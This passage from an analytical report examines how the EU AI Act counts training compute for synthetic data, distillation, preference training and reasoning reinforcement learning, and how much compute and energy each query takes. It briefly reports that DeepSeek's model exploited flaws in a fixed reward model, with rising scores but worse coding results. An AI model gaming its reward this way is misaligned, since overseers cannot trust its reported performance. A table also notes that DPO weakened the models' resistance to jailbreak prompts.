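These rules apply only to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission counts only compute that directly updates the weights for the 10²³ FLOP level at which it presumes that a language model is general-purpose. A small model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP on data that took 10²⁴ FLOP to generate would be below that level.

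### Measured cases

Microsoft's phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the short formula. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, or 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

The 25% is hard to check because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) report about 400 billion tokens of synthetic data in *Phi-4 Technical Report*. If GPT-4o generated only those tokens, using 25% of the pre-training budget would imply about 260 billion active parameters. But the pipeline generated more tokens than it kept, because models criticized and rewrote their own drafts and, for some questions, produced several answers and took a majority vote. If GPT-4o generated three tokens for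 each one kept, a model of that size would have used 75% of the budget.

Phi-4's developers saved compute by reusing generated text. Synthetic text and rewritten web pages supplied 55% of the model's training tokens, but the developers' data table lists only about 580 billion distinct tokens of this kind. Training made 13.8 passes over the synthetic text and 5.2 over the rewritten pages. Generating new text for every pass would have taken more than nine times as much compute. In smaller tests, models trained with 12 passes over synthetic data outperformed models trained with 4 passes and more web text.

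DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, is a student model with 66 million parameters trained from BERT, which has 110 million. It scored 77.0 on the GLUE language benchmark, against BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI says it needed 3% of BERT's training compute, but that percentage matches a comparison with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 V100s for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours, and compared this with the 24,576 GPU-hours used for RoBERTa.

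DistilBERT also started with some of BERT's weights, copied from every other layer. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher but includes the compute used to train any weights the developer starts from, so BERT's training compute would count. Starting from random weights instead lowered DistilBERT's GLUE score by 3.7 points, while dropping the loss on the teacher's probabilities lowered it by 3.0.

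Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth, and that one of them, Maverick, was "codistilled". In codistillation, the teacher and student train at the same time, so the forward passes of the teacher's own training can also produce the probabilities the student learns from. For the hypothetical student, ordinary distillation on all 20 trillion tokens of text would add 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of teacher forward passes. Codistillation could add almost none, because those passes would already be part of the teacher's training, which the Commission excludes.

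Synthetic data also includes more than text for the student model to train on. Moonshot AI used models to generate training environments for its Kimi K2 model, including tools, tasks and grading criteria. Epoch AI argues that current counting rules don't neatly cover the compute used for such environments.

### Should reusable data count?

Erben and colleagues recommend leaving the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data out of a model's training compute. They compare this data to text written by people. A developer can store it, sell it or train other models on it, and generating it doesn't directly update the student model's weights. They acknowledge that the AI Act's wording suggests counting this compute.

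Reusability is a weak reason to exclude the compute, because a base model's weights are reusable too, and the same study counts the base model's full training compute in every model fine-tuned from it. Whether other developers could use the dataset also has no effect on how much it improved the student.

Their recommendation is hard to reconcile with their treatment of distillation. They count the teacher's forward passes when the student learns from probabilities because, they say, this signal depends on the student's current state. But a frozen teacher gives the same probabilities for a fixed text whatever the student's state, so a developer could store and reuse those too. If the hypothetical student learned from the teacher's probabilities on its ordinary text, they would attribute 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to it, four times its total with synthetic text.

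Erben and colleagues also argue that filtering makes it impossible to give a consistent amount of compute per sample, since one developer might keep 1 answer in 10 and another 1 in 100. This is a problem for an outsider who sees only the finished dataset, but the developer can multiply all the tokens it generated, including those it discarded, by 2N.

Their fairness argument is stronger, because the count should not depend on whether a company generated its data or bought it. The Commission's rule meets this standard in principle, since it covers all private synthetic data, whoever generated it. In practice, the buyer has to estimate compute that the seller may never have recorded.

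Excluding public data lets developers get around the threshold. The hypothetical developer could publish the 500 billion tokens it kept and cut its total almost in half, although competitors could then use them. Casper and colleagues suggest a six-month exception for a developer's own open releases, which would prevent this.

### Can developers trace it?

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to exclude synthetic data generation from the training compute count. It argued that developers rarely use an entire synthetic dataset in the final training mixture, and that isolating the compute used to generate the part they do use is technically infeasible. The Commission kept synthetic data generation in the count.

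Because the final rule counts discarded samples, developers need only the total compute for the pipeline, not the portion behind the samples they used. They can get that total from the number of tokens generated or from chip-hours. The phi-4 developers published the share, number of distinct tokens and number of passes for each of five data sources, which suggests that such records exist. The submission calls training compute "readily trackable", although the phrase refers to compute in general.

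The objection is stronger for mixed data. Phi-4's developers put human-written and synthetic code in one category, and their two totals for synthetic text, 400 billion and 580 billion tokens, don't obviously agree. A company that runs every web page through a model to clean it may not be able to clearly separate curating data from generating it. The Commission also doesn't explain how to divide the compute when one dataset trains several models.

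### When another company owns the teacher

If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer usually doesn't know N. Suppose the hypothetical developer bought its 5 trillion tokens from a provider and could only guess that the teacher had between 100 billion and 1 trillion active parameters. Generating the answers would have taken between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the student's total would be between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes the threshold and is much wider than the 30% error the Commission allows.

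Casper and colleagues suggest estimating such compute from context and the market price of computing. At $1 per million tokens, 5 trillion tokens would cost $5 million. Erben and colleagues cite a price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, so $5 million would buy 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with the 5 × 10²⁴ actually used. At $10 per million tokens, the estimate would be 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the token price includes the provider's profit and chips generating text often run at low utilization, this method is better for setting an upper limit than for estimating the amount.

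Casper and colleagues want developers who trained the teacher model themselves to count its training compute. This is meant to close what they call the "distillation loophole", in which a developer uses the output of a compute-intensive model to train a student with much less compute, then reports only the student's compute. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training the R1 model that had helped to train V3. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so adding R1's full training compute would count the base model twice.

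Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version excludes the compute used to train them. Phi-4's scores give some support for the exclusion. Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, by 56.1 to 50.6 on the GPQA science questions, but scored 3.0 against 39.4 on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts. Adding GPT-4o's training compute to phi-4's total would wrongly suggest that phi-4 had all of its teacher's abilities. But if a developer kept a very large teacher private and released only its students, the teacher's compute would not appear in any released model's total. Listing the teacher's compute separately would disclose it without inflating the student's figure.

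### Preference training: 5 × 10²⁰ against 4 × 10²⁵

Some synthetic data consists of judgments about which answer is better. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training open models, describes a typical pipeline. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool write answers. GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The developers then pair the answer that has the highest average rating with a lower-rated one.

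They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The method compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy saved before this stage. Training takes 6N FLOP per token and the frozen copy takes 2N, for a total of 8N. Erben and colleagues apply this to Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 405B, and assume 150 million tokens:

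8 × 405 × 10⁹ × 150 × 10⁶ = 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Llama's training took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 80,000 times the estimate of about 5 × 10²⁰ for training Tülu 405B on answer pairs. The token count used in that estimate may be too low. The smaller Tülu 70B used 334,302 pairs, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. If the 405B model used the same number and every answer reached the limit, the total would be 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, still about 0.01% of Llama's compute.

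Writing and grading the answers also takes little compute. Generating four 500-token answers to each of 354,000 prompts and grading each answer four times would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, even if every model involved had a trillion active parameters. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute because the data are reusable. The Commission would count it only if the data were private.

Erben and colleagues call the gain from DPO marginal, citing a rise in average score from 58.2 to 61.2. Those scores seem to come from an 8-billion-parameter model, not the 405B one. *Tulu 3* reports that some skills changed by more than the average score did in its final 8B and 70B models.

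| Score | 8B before DPO | 8B after | 70B before DPO | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Resisting "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 88.3 | 69.7 | 93.7 | 69.0 |

The last row gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused when users wrapped them in prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. DPO took 80 H100-hours for the 8B model and 1,216 for the 70B model, compared with 1.46 million and 7.0 million for Meta's training of the underlying Llama models. DPO added less than 0.02% to the 70B model's training compute, but it made the model much better at mathematics and reduced the share of these requests it refused from nearly all to about two-thirds.

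The judge's size made little difference. The developers trained models on ratings from five different judges, and average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B, which took several times as much compute to train as the 70B version, gave 57.2. Counting the judge's training compute toward the student's total would therefore add a large amount that made almost no difference to the result.

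Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking below a 20% cut-off unless a regulator asks for it, and DPO falls far below that cut-off. They recognize that such training can strengthen abilities that matter for systemic risk, but a regulator could not tell from a figure of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP which abilities had changed, or that the model had become easier to jailbreak.

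## Reinforcement learning and reasoning training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data as it learns. Developers use this method after pre-training, and since OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 they have relied on it to train models that reason at length before answering. Each run combines inference with training, so neither the 6ND formula nor the usual utilization range applies.

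### One training step

The best-documented case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning alone to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on R1-Zero and its successor R1, R1-Zero writes 16 complete answers, called rollouts, to each of 32 questions in each training step.

A checker then scores the rollouts. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the correct one and awards 1 or 0. For a coding problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. Where no program can judge the answer, as with creative writing, the score comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

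The weight update depends on how each answer's score compares with the others in its group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the group. A penalty also discourages the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself, called the reference model, which must also process the same tokens.

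### Counting the operations

If a program does the scoring, the usual rates for a model with N active parameters give:

C = 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

A reward model with M active parameters adds 2M FLOP for each token it processes, and a reference model adds another 2N FLOP per token. The table applies this to a model with 100 billion active parameters that generates 1 trillion tokens.

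| Step | Every rollout used once | A tenth of the tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²³ |
| Training on them | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² |
| Total | 8 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Total with a reward model of the same size | 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Discarding nine-tenths of the generated tokens before training lowers the total compute for a given number of rollouts, but it raises the compute per token trained on from 8N to 26N FLOP. To train on 1 trillion tokens, a developer must then generate 10 trillion, for a total of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

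The token count should include both the text the model reads and the text it writes. DeepSeek's mathematics questions average only 122 tokens, so they add little to the total when answers are thousands of tokens long. A model learning to use tools may read far more than it writes, because its input includes web pages, files and error messages.

Under the test that Erben and colleagues propose, rollouts count towards a model's training compute, as AlphaGo Zero's practice games do.

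### Why chip-hours and operations diverge

During training, a chip can process all the tokens in a text at once, because the text already exists. During generation, it produces one token at a time and has to read the active weights from memory for each one. Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion FLOP/s but reads only 3 trillion bytes a second, and each weight takes up two bytes. It can read 1.5 trillion weights a second and do 2 FLOP with each, which is at most 0.3% of its peak. Generating 100 answers at once lets it use each weight 100 times per read, which raises the limit to 30%, but the chip also has to fetch stored information about the earlier tokens of every answer.

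Chips also wait for the slowest answer in each round. R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers per round and used them for 16 training steps, so its 10,400 steps took 650 rounds. Training lasted 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek served the finished model at about 50 tokens per second per user. At that speed, an answer at the 32,768-token limit would take 11 minutes, and one at the 65,536-token limit that DeepSeek set late in training would take 22. DeepSeek shortened the wait by having the model predict several tokens ahead and then check the predictions. Wrong predictions also use operations, which are left out of compute estimates based only on finished tokens.

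Environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks, cause another delay. DeepSeek's code executors and answer checkers run on CPUs and are slow, so its software runs them while the GPUs generate and score other answers. Neither FLOP counts nor GPU-hour totals include this CPU work, much of which is integer arithmetic. If the GPUs have to wait for it, the wait adds GPU-hours but no FLOP.

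Denain and Wu allow for these effects by assuming a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. Their appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning instead, so they evidently had little evidence for either range. The assumed utilization strongly affects the estimate. In the 100-billion-parameter example with every rollout used once, if H100s generate at 5% of their 16-bit peak and train at 30%, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP but two-thirds of the 1.7 million GPU-hours. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 30% throughout would estimate 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the true figure.

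### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which predates today's language models, has the most extreme ratio of generation to training compute. For each move in its practice games, it ran a search in which its neural network suggested moves and the search explored the positions that could follow. The search produced a better suggestion, which became a training example for the network. Erben and colleagues give 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP for each search, which is 540 times the compute used to train on the move. Training on a position takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so the search must have run the network about 1,600 times per move.

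When a language model trains on each rollout once, generation takes a third as much compute as training. To match AlphaGo Zero's ratio of generation to training compute, a developer would have to train on only one in every 1,620 tokens it generated. Counting only training passes would therefore miss a quarter of the compute in the first case and nearly all of it in the second.

### DeepSeek-R1, estimated and then published

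Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifth of the compute for pre-training the base model. DeepSeek hadn't published its batch sizes, so Epoch AI used those from one of the company's earlier papers and warned that they were the biggest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek published the actual batch sizes in a later version of the R1 paper.

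| | Epoch AI's assumption | From DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Tokens, at 4,000 per answer | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| FLOP, at 8 per active parameter per token | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²¹ |

The early estimate was about 100 times too high, if the average answer length of 4,000 tokens that Epoch AI read from a chart is right. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, the total would still be below the early estimate, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of pre-training.

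The published chip-hours also rule out the early figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800-hours, enough for at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in BF16. Reaching the early figure would have required running the chips at about 85% of their peak for 8-bit arithmetic, more than four times the utilization DeepSeek achieved in pre-training against the same peak.

Creating data for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) took another 5,000 GPU-hours, and training R1 took 41,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000. This figure excludes DeepSeek's trial runs on a smaller model. It also excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

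The ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pre-training compute therefore depends on the unit. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.6% as many GPU-hours as the 2.788 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, but about 0.2% as many operations. Each GPU processed about 1,540 tokens per second during pre-training and about 60 during reinforcement learning. The implied utilization during reinforcement learning is 1.8% of the BF16 peak, or 2.6% after adding the reference model and the extra arithmetic in DeepSeek's attention design, which roughly doubles the operations needed for generation at this length.

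Epoch AI's cost estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was much closer than its FLOP estimate. It was about $1 million, five times the actual $202,000. Epoch AI overestimated the number of tokens, but it also overestimated utilization by assuming it would be similar to pre-training, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

Erben and colleagues use the one-fifth figure as their example of reasoning training, and the Epoch AI essay with Google DeepMind staff repeats it. The corrected figure strengthens their point that a small amount of reinforcement learning can bring large gains. By DeepSeek's later figures, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with less than 4% of the GPU-hours used to train the base model.

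### OpenAI, xAI and the other labs in 2025

OpenAI has not published absolute training compute figures for o1 or o3. When it announced o3, it showed a chart on which o3 had ten times the training compute of o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the chart must show only the compute used for reasoning training, because an early version of o1 shown with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25% on AIME, which is too high for a model with so little training in total.

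Epoch AI also reasoned that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude below the largest training runs, because two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had used more than 10²³ FLOP for reasoning. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's reinforcement learning took 140,000 H100-hours, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed 30% utilization. At the 2% to 3% utilization implied for R1-Zero, it would be closer to 10²² FLOP. Both examples now look much weaker as a guide to o1 and o3.

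Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how the balance between pre-training and post-training compute shifted at OpenAI. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made extra post-training so effective that a model could match an older one with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs about as well as one built with the newer methods using $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

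That explains how OpenAI could make a better model for less, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that scaling up post-training takes a lot of specially prepared data and many experiments, which need more time and compute on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. The comparison covers only final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The tenfold saving is approximate and varies by benchmark.

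Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline, and it seems to have done so. The *New York Times* figure for GPT-6 Astra is nearly 10²⁷ operations, while Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 used slightly less training compute than Grok 4, which it puts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Outside estimates of xAI's compute differ by roughly a factor of ten. Transformer reports a suggestion that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and other estimates nearer 10²⁶. Almost any plausible amount of reinforcement learning would fall within that uncertainty, so a total for Grok 4 is weak evidence of how xAI divided its compute.

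### Did it grow tenfold every few months?

The claim that compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every three to five months began as a projection. The models o1 and o3 came four months apart, and Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that if jumps like the one between them continued, reasoning training would catch up with total training compute within about a year. Growth would then slow to the overall rate of about fourfold a year. The later essay with Google DeepMind staff presents the tenfold rate as past growth.

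Steady tenfold growth every five months would multiply compute by about 40,000 from January 2025 to December 2026. Starting from the early estimate for DeepSeek-R1, compute would reach 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 20 times the figure for all of GPT-6 Astra's training. Starting from the corrected estimate, it would reach 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is possible for one of the largest developers. Tenfold growth every three months would give an impossible 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP even from the corrected estimate.

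Developers have published few 2026 figures comparing the compute used for reinforcement learning and pre-training. The clearest come from Cursor, which builds on other companies' open models. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute for Composer 1.5's reinforcement learning than was used to pre-train its base model, after a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning on the same base.

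| Model | Training after the base model | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% of FLOP |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 140,000 H100-hours | 0.5% of GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 101,000 H800-hours | 3.6% of GPU-hours |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | 4,000 A100-hours, all post-training | 1.7% of GPU-hours |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | reinforcement learning | over 100% of compute |
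| Composer 2 (2026) | all of Cursor's training | about 300% of compute |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | all of Cursor's training | about 570% of compute |

The figures for the two reasoning models at the top are low partly because Microsoft and NVIDIA first fine-tuned them on reasoning examples generated by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Some of the reinforcement learning behind the two models' abilities therefore took place during the training of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

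Cursor's last two rows also include further pre-training, and its own share of compute, relative to the same base, less than doubled between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Digital Applied concludes that post-training now generally uses more compute than pre-training at frontier labs, but one company that doesn't pre-train its own base is weak evidence. Anthropic says most of its frontier models stay within 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, but doesn't give post-training's share.

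The forecast correctly predicted that growth at this speed could not last. It also predicted that reasoning training would catch up with pre-training at the largest labs in 2026, but people outside those labs do not know whether it has.

The returns from further growth in reinforcement learning compute are also disputed. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, or about a tenfold increase for each threefold increase in inference. He expects further increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3. If so, developers may be getting more from each operation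 while their compute totals grow slowly.

### Should the reward model's training count?

The European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model, as they do for a teacher model in distillation. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff call this a gap in a joint essay. They argue that the quality of a reward model's scores directly determines what the trained model learns, and that building a reward model can require millions of sample answers. They note that OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

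That example is good evidence that reward models affect capability, but it doesn't show that the missing compute is large. DeepSeek's figures suggest it can be tiny. The company trained two reward models with the same architecture as R1, one on 66,000 pairs of answers and the other on 106,000 single answers. Each was trained for one pass over its dataset, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Even if every answer had reached the limit, training both models would have taken about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.01% of the compute used to pre-train V3.

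Erben and colleagues take a position between the two. They count the compute a frozen reward model uses to score answers but not the compute that trained it. They count both when two models train together and each depends on the other's current state. A developer that keeps retraining its reward model on the newest rollouts comes close to this second case. One reason to keep retraining is that DeepSeek found its model learned to exploit flaws in a fixed reward model, earning rising scores while its results on programming contests got worse. DeepSeek therefore used reward models in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, and avoided them for reasoning tasks. A developer that relied on reward models for longer might have to retrain them many times, and the Commission's exclusion would then leave out more compute.

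Counting all the compute behind a reward model to close the gap could count the base model's training more than once. If DeepSeek built its reward models from V3's weights, as the shared architecture suggests, this would add V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to R1's total again for each reward model. Counting only the training that turned the base model into a reward model would avoid this, and developers could calculate it from the same records of tokens and steps that they keep for the main model.

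## Compute and energy used to answer a single query

A trained model answers a query in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes all the prompt tokens together. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In both phases, the chip saves each token's attention keys and values in a KV cache. Without this cache, it would have to process the whole text again to generate each new token.

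### Counting the operations

The usual estimate is 2N FLOP per token read or written, where N is the number of active parameters. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 500-token answer, and reading a 100-token question adds another 20%.

That count leaves out attention, which matters more in long texts. In a standard transformer of width d, attention adds T/(6d) times the 2N for a token with T earlier tokens. For example, in a standard model 10,240 wide with 80 layers and about 100 billion weights, attention adds less than 1% for a token that follows 500 others and about 230% for one that follows 142,000. Models that limit attention in most layers to a short window, as Beam does, avoid most of this added arithmetic.

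An input of 142,000 tokens is ordinary for a coding agent, a model that reads files, runs programs and edits code on its own. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis built its AgentX benchmark from recordings of coding agents at work. The first dataset came from 393 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, and the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026).

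Most of that input is old text, because each request repeats the session so far and adds a little, such as a file the agent has just opened. If the provider has kept the KV cache from the previous request, the chip processes only the new part. SemiAnalysis reports reuse above 95% for traffic of this kind. The table shows how reuse affects the median request on the 100-billion-parameter model, leaving out attention.

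| Part of the request | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | 444 | 8.9 × 10¹³ |
| Reading the prompt, 95% reused | 7,100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reading the prompt, nothing reused | 142,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

Even with 95% reuse, reading takes 16 times as much compute as writing. Without reuse, it takes 320 times as much.

Cache reuse also makes published token counts hard to convert into FLOP. The throughput figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes another benchmark for agents, include prompt tokens read from the KV cache. Multiplying a token count that includes cached tokens by 2N would overstate the compute for the request above about 19-fold.

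How much a provider can reuse depends on where it keeps the cache. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested this on a server with eight recent NVIDIA GPUs (B300s), running 512 coding sessions at once for eight hours. When the server kept the cache only in the GPUs' own memory, 60% of the text it read was text it had already processed in the same session. Adding a shared set of storage drives raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). WEKA sells such storage and so had an interest in the result, but the arithmetic in the table makes a large gain plausible.

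### Why the same FLOP can cost very different amounts

When a model generates an answer, most of the chip's arithmetic circuits are idle while data is fetched from memory, as they are when it generates rollouts in reinforcement learning. Serving many users at once lets them share each read of the weights, but each user's KV cache must be read separately.

In the standard model above, each token adds a key and a value of 10,240 numbers each to the cache in all 80 layers, which takes 3.3 megabytes at two bytes per number. A 600-token chat takes up 2 gigabytes, and a 142,000-token coding session 465 gigabytes, nearly six times the memory of an H100. Current designs make the cache several times smaller by sharing or compressing keys and values, but long sessions still spread across many chips, which then have to exchange data.

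Providers also choose how many users to serve at once. In November 2026 the industry group MLCommons published results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second, or about 32 for each user, and one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, a system of the same class generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. Total output was 61 times higher with 1,536 requests, although the FLOP per token are about the same.

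Software and the connections between GPUs also affect speed. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X sped up from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on one model between February and May 2026, after three changes to an open-source program. Each NVIDIA B200 served DeepSeek-R1 at 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-GPU server and at 4,130 in a rack that links 72 GPUs. Since R1 has 37 billion active parameters, those speeds use roughly 3% and 13% of the chip's 16-bit peak, if they count only tokens the chip processed.

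### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI published an index in November 2026 that rates chips by how much inference they can do. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It holds the workload fixed and rates each chip's capacity as a multiple of the GB300's, an NVIDIA chip. Nexithon Technologies reports two of the results, both for agent work.

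| Comparison, per chip | By 8-bit FLOP/s | By the index |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 against H100 | 2.5 times | about 25 times |
| GB300 in a 72-GPU rack against B300 in an 8-GPU server | about equal | about 1.9 times |

The index can reverse a ranking based on FLOP/s. Ten H100s have four times the capacity of one GB300 in FLOP/s but two-fifths of its capacity by the index. The B300 and the GB300 use the same silicon, so the difference between them comes from the number of GPUs that can exchange data quickly.

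These figures are modelled, and the gap between an H100 and a GB300 is probably smaller for short chats than for agent work, which involves long texts and so benefits more from memory and fast links. A separate test suggests that the index doesn't overstate the gap for agents, though. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions to find how many agents a system can serve while still answering each one fast enough. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports that one GB300 supported 57.5 agents, 41 times the 1.4 supported by an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The result depends on the speed targets, because a chip that barely meets them supports very few agents.

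The index measures how much serving a chip can do, not how many operations it performs, so it can't replace FLOP in a compute total. It is more useful for estimating how many users a stock of chips can serve. Li uses it this way in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that capacity for agent work grew much faster than 8-bit compute, which grew 2.6-fold.

### From tokens to watt-hours

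An energy estimate divides the FLOP by the speed the chip really reaches and multiplies the resulting time by its power draw. Epoch AI does this for a typical ChatGPT query, assuming 100 billion active parameters, a 500-token answer and an H100 at 10% utilization:

10¹⁴ FLOP ÷ (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.10) ≈ 1 second

1 second × 1,500 W × 70% = 1,050 joules ≈ 0.3 watt-hours (Wh)

The 1,500 watts are about twice the H100's rating because they include a share of the power used by the server and the building. The 70% allows for chips that draw less than their maximum power. Utilization is the least certain number in the calculation. At the 3% utilization implied by the slower B200 result, the same answer would take about 1 Wh.

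An often-repeated 2023 estimate put a query at about 3 Wh, assuming 4,000 input tokens, 2,000 output tokens, older A100 chips and a large dense model. According to Global Footprint Network (2026), Epoch AI traced most of the tenfold gap between this estimate and a newer, lower one to differences in these assumptions. Each estimate could be reasonable for the query it describes.

The same method works for longer tasks. The reasoning answer in the next table is assumed to be 20,000 tokens long, below the 32,768-token limit that DeepSeek set for most of R1-Zero's training. The agent makes 500 requests of the median AgentX size, one every 30 seconds for a little over four hours. Utilization is 10% for writing and an assumed 30% for reading, which is closer to the figures for training because the chip can process the new tokens together.

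| Task | New tokens read | Tokens written | FLOP | H100 time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | ignored | 500 | 10¹⁴ | 1 second | 0.3 Wh |
| Long reasoning answer | ignored | 20,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 40 seconds | 12 Wh |
| Agent, 95% of input reused | 3.6 million | 222,000 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 47 minutes | 830 Wh |
| Agent, nothing reused | 71 million | 222,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 13 hours | 14,000 Wh |

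With 95% reuse, the agent uses about as much energy as 2,800 short answers. Attention over the long history could raise that roughly threefold in a standard model. The table also leaves out the computers that run the agent's tools.

Simon P. Couch, who uses Claude Code heavily, made an estimate of the same order. He put a day's use at the equivalent of 4,400 typical queries, according to Simon Willison's weblog. At 0.3 Wh each, that is 1.3 kWh, about one dishwasher cycle. Most agent tasks use much less. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, Koparkar (2026) cites data showing that agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If energy rose in proportion, such a workload would use only 4 or 5 Wh.

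### What published measurements include

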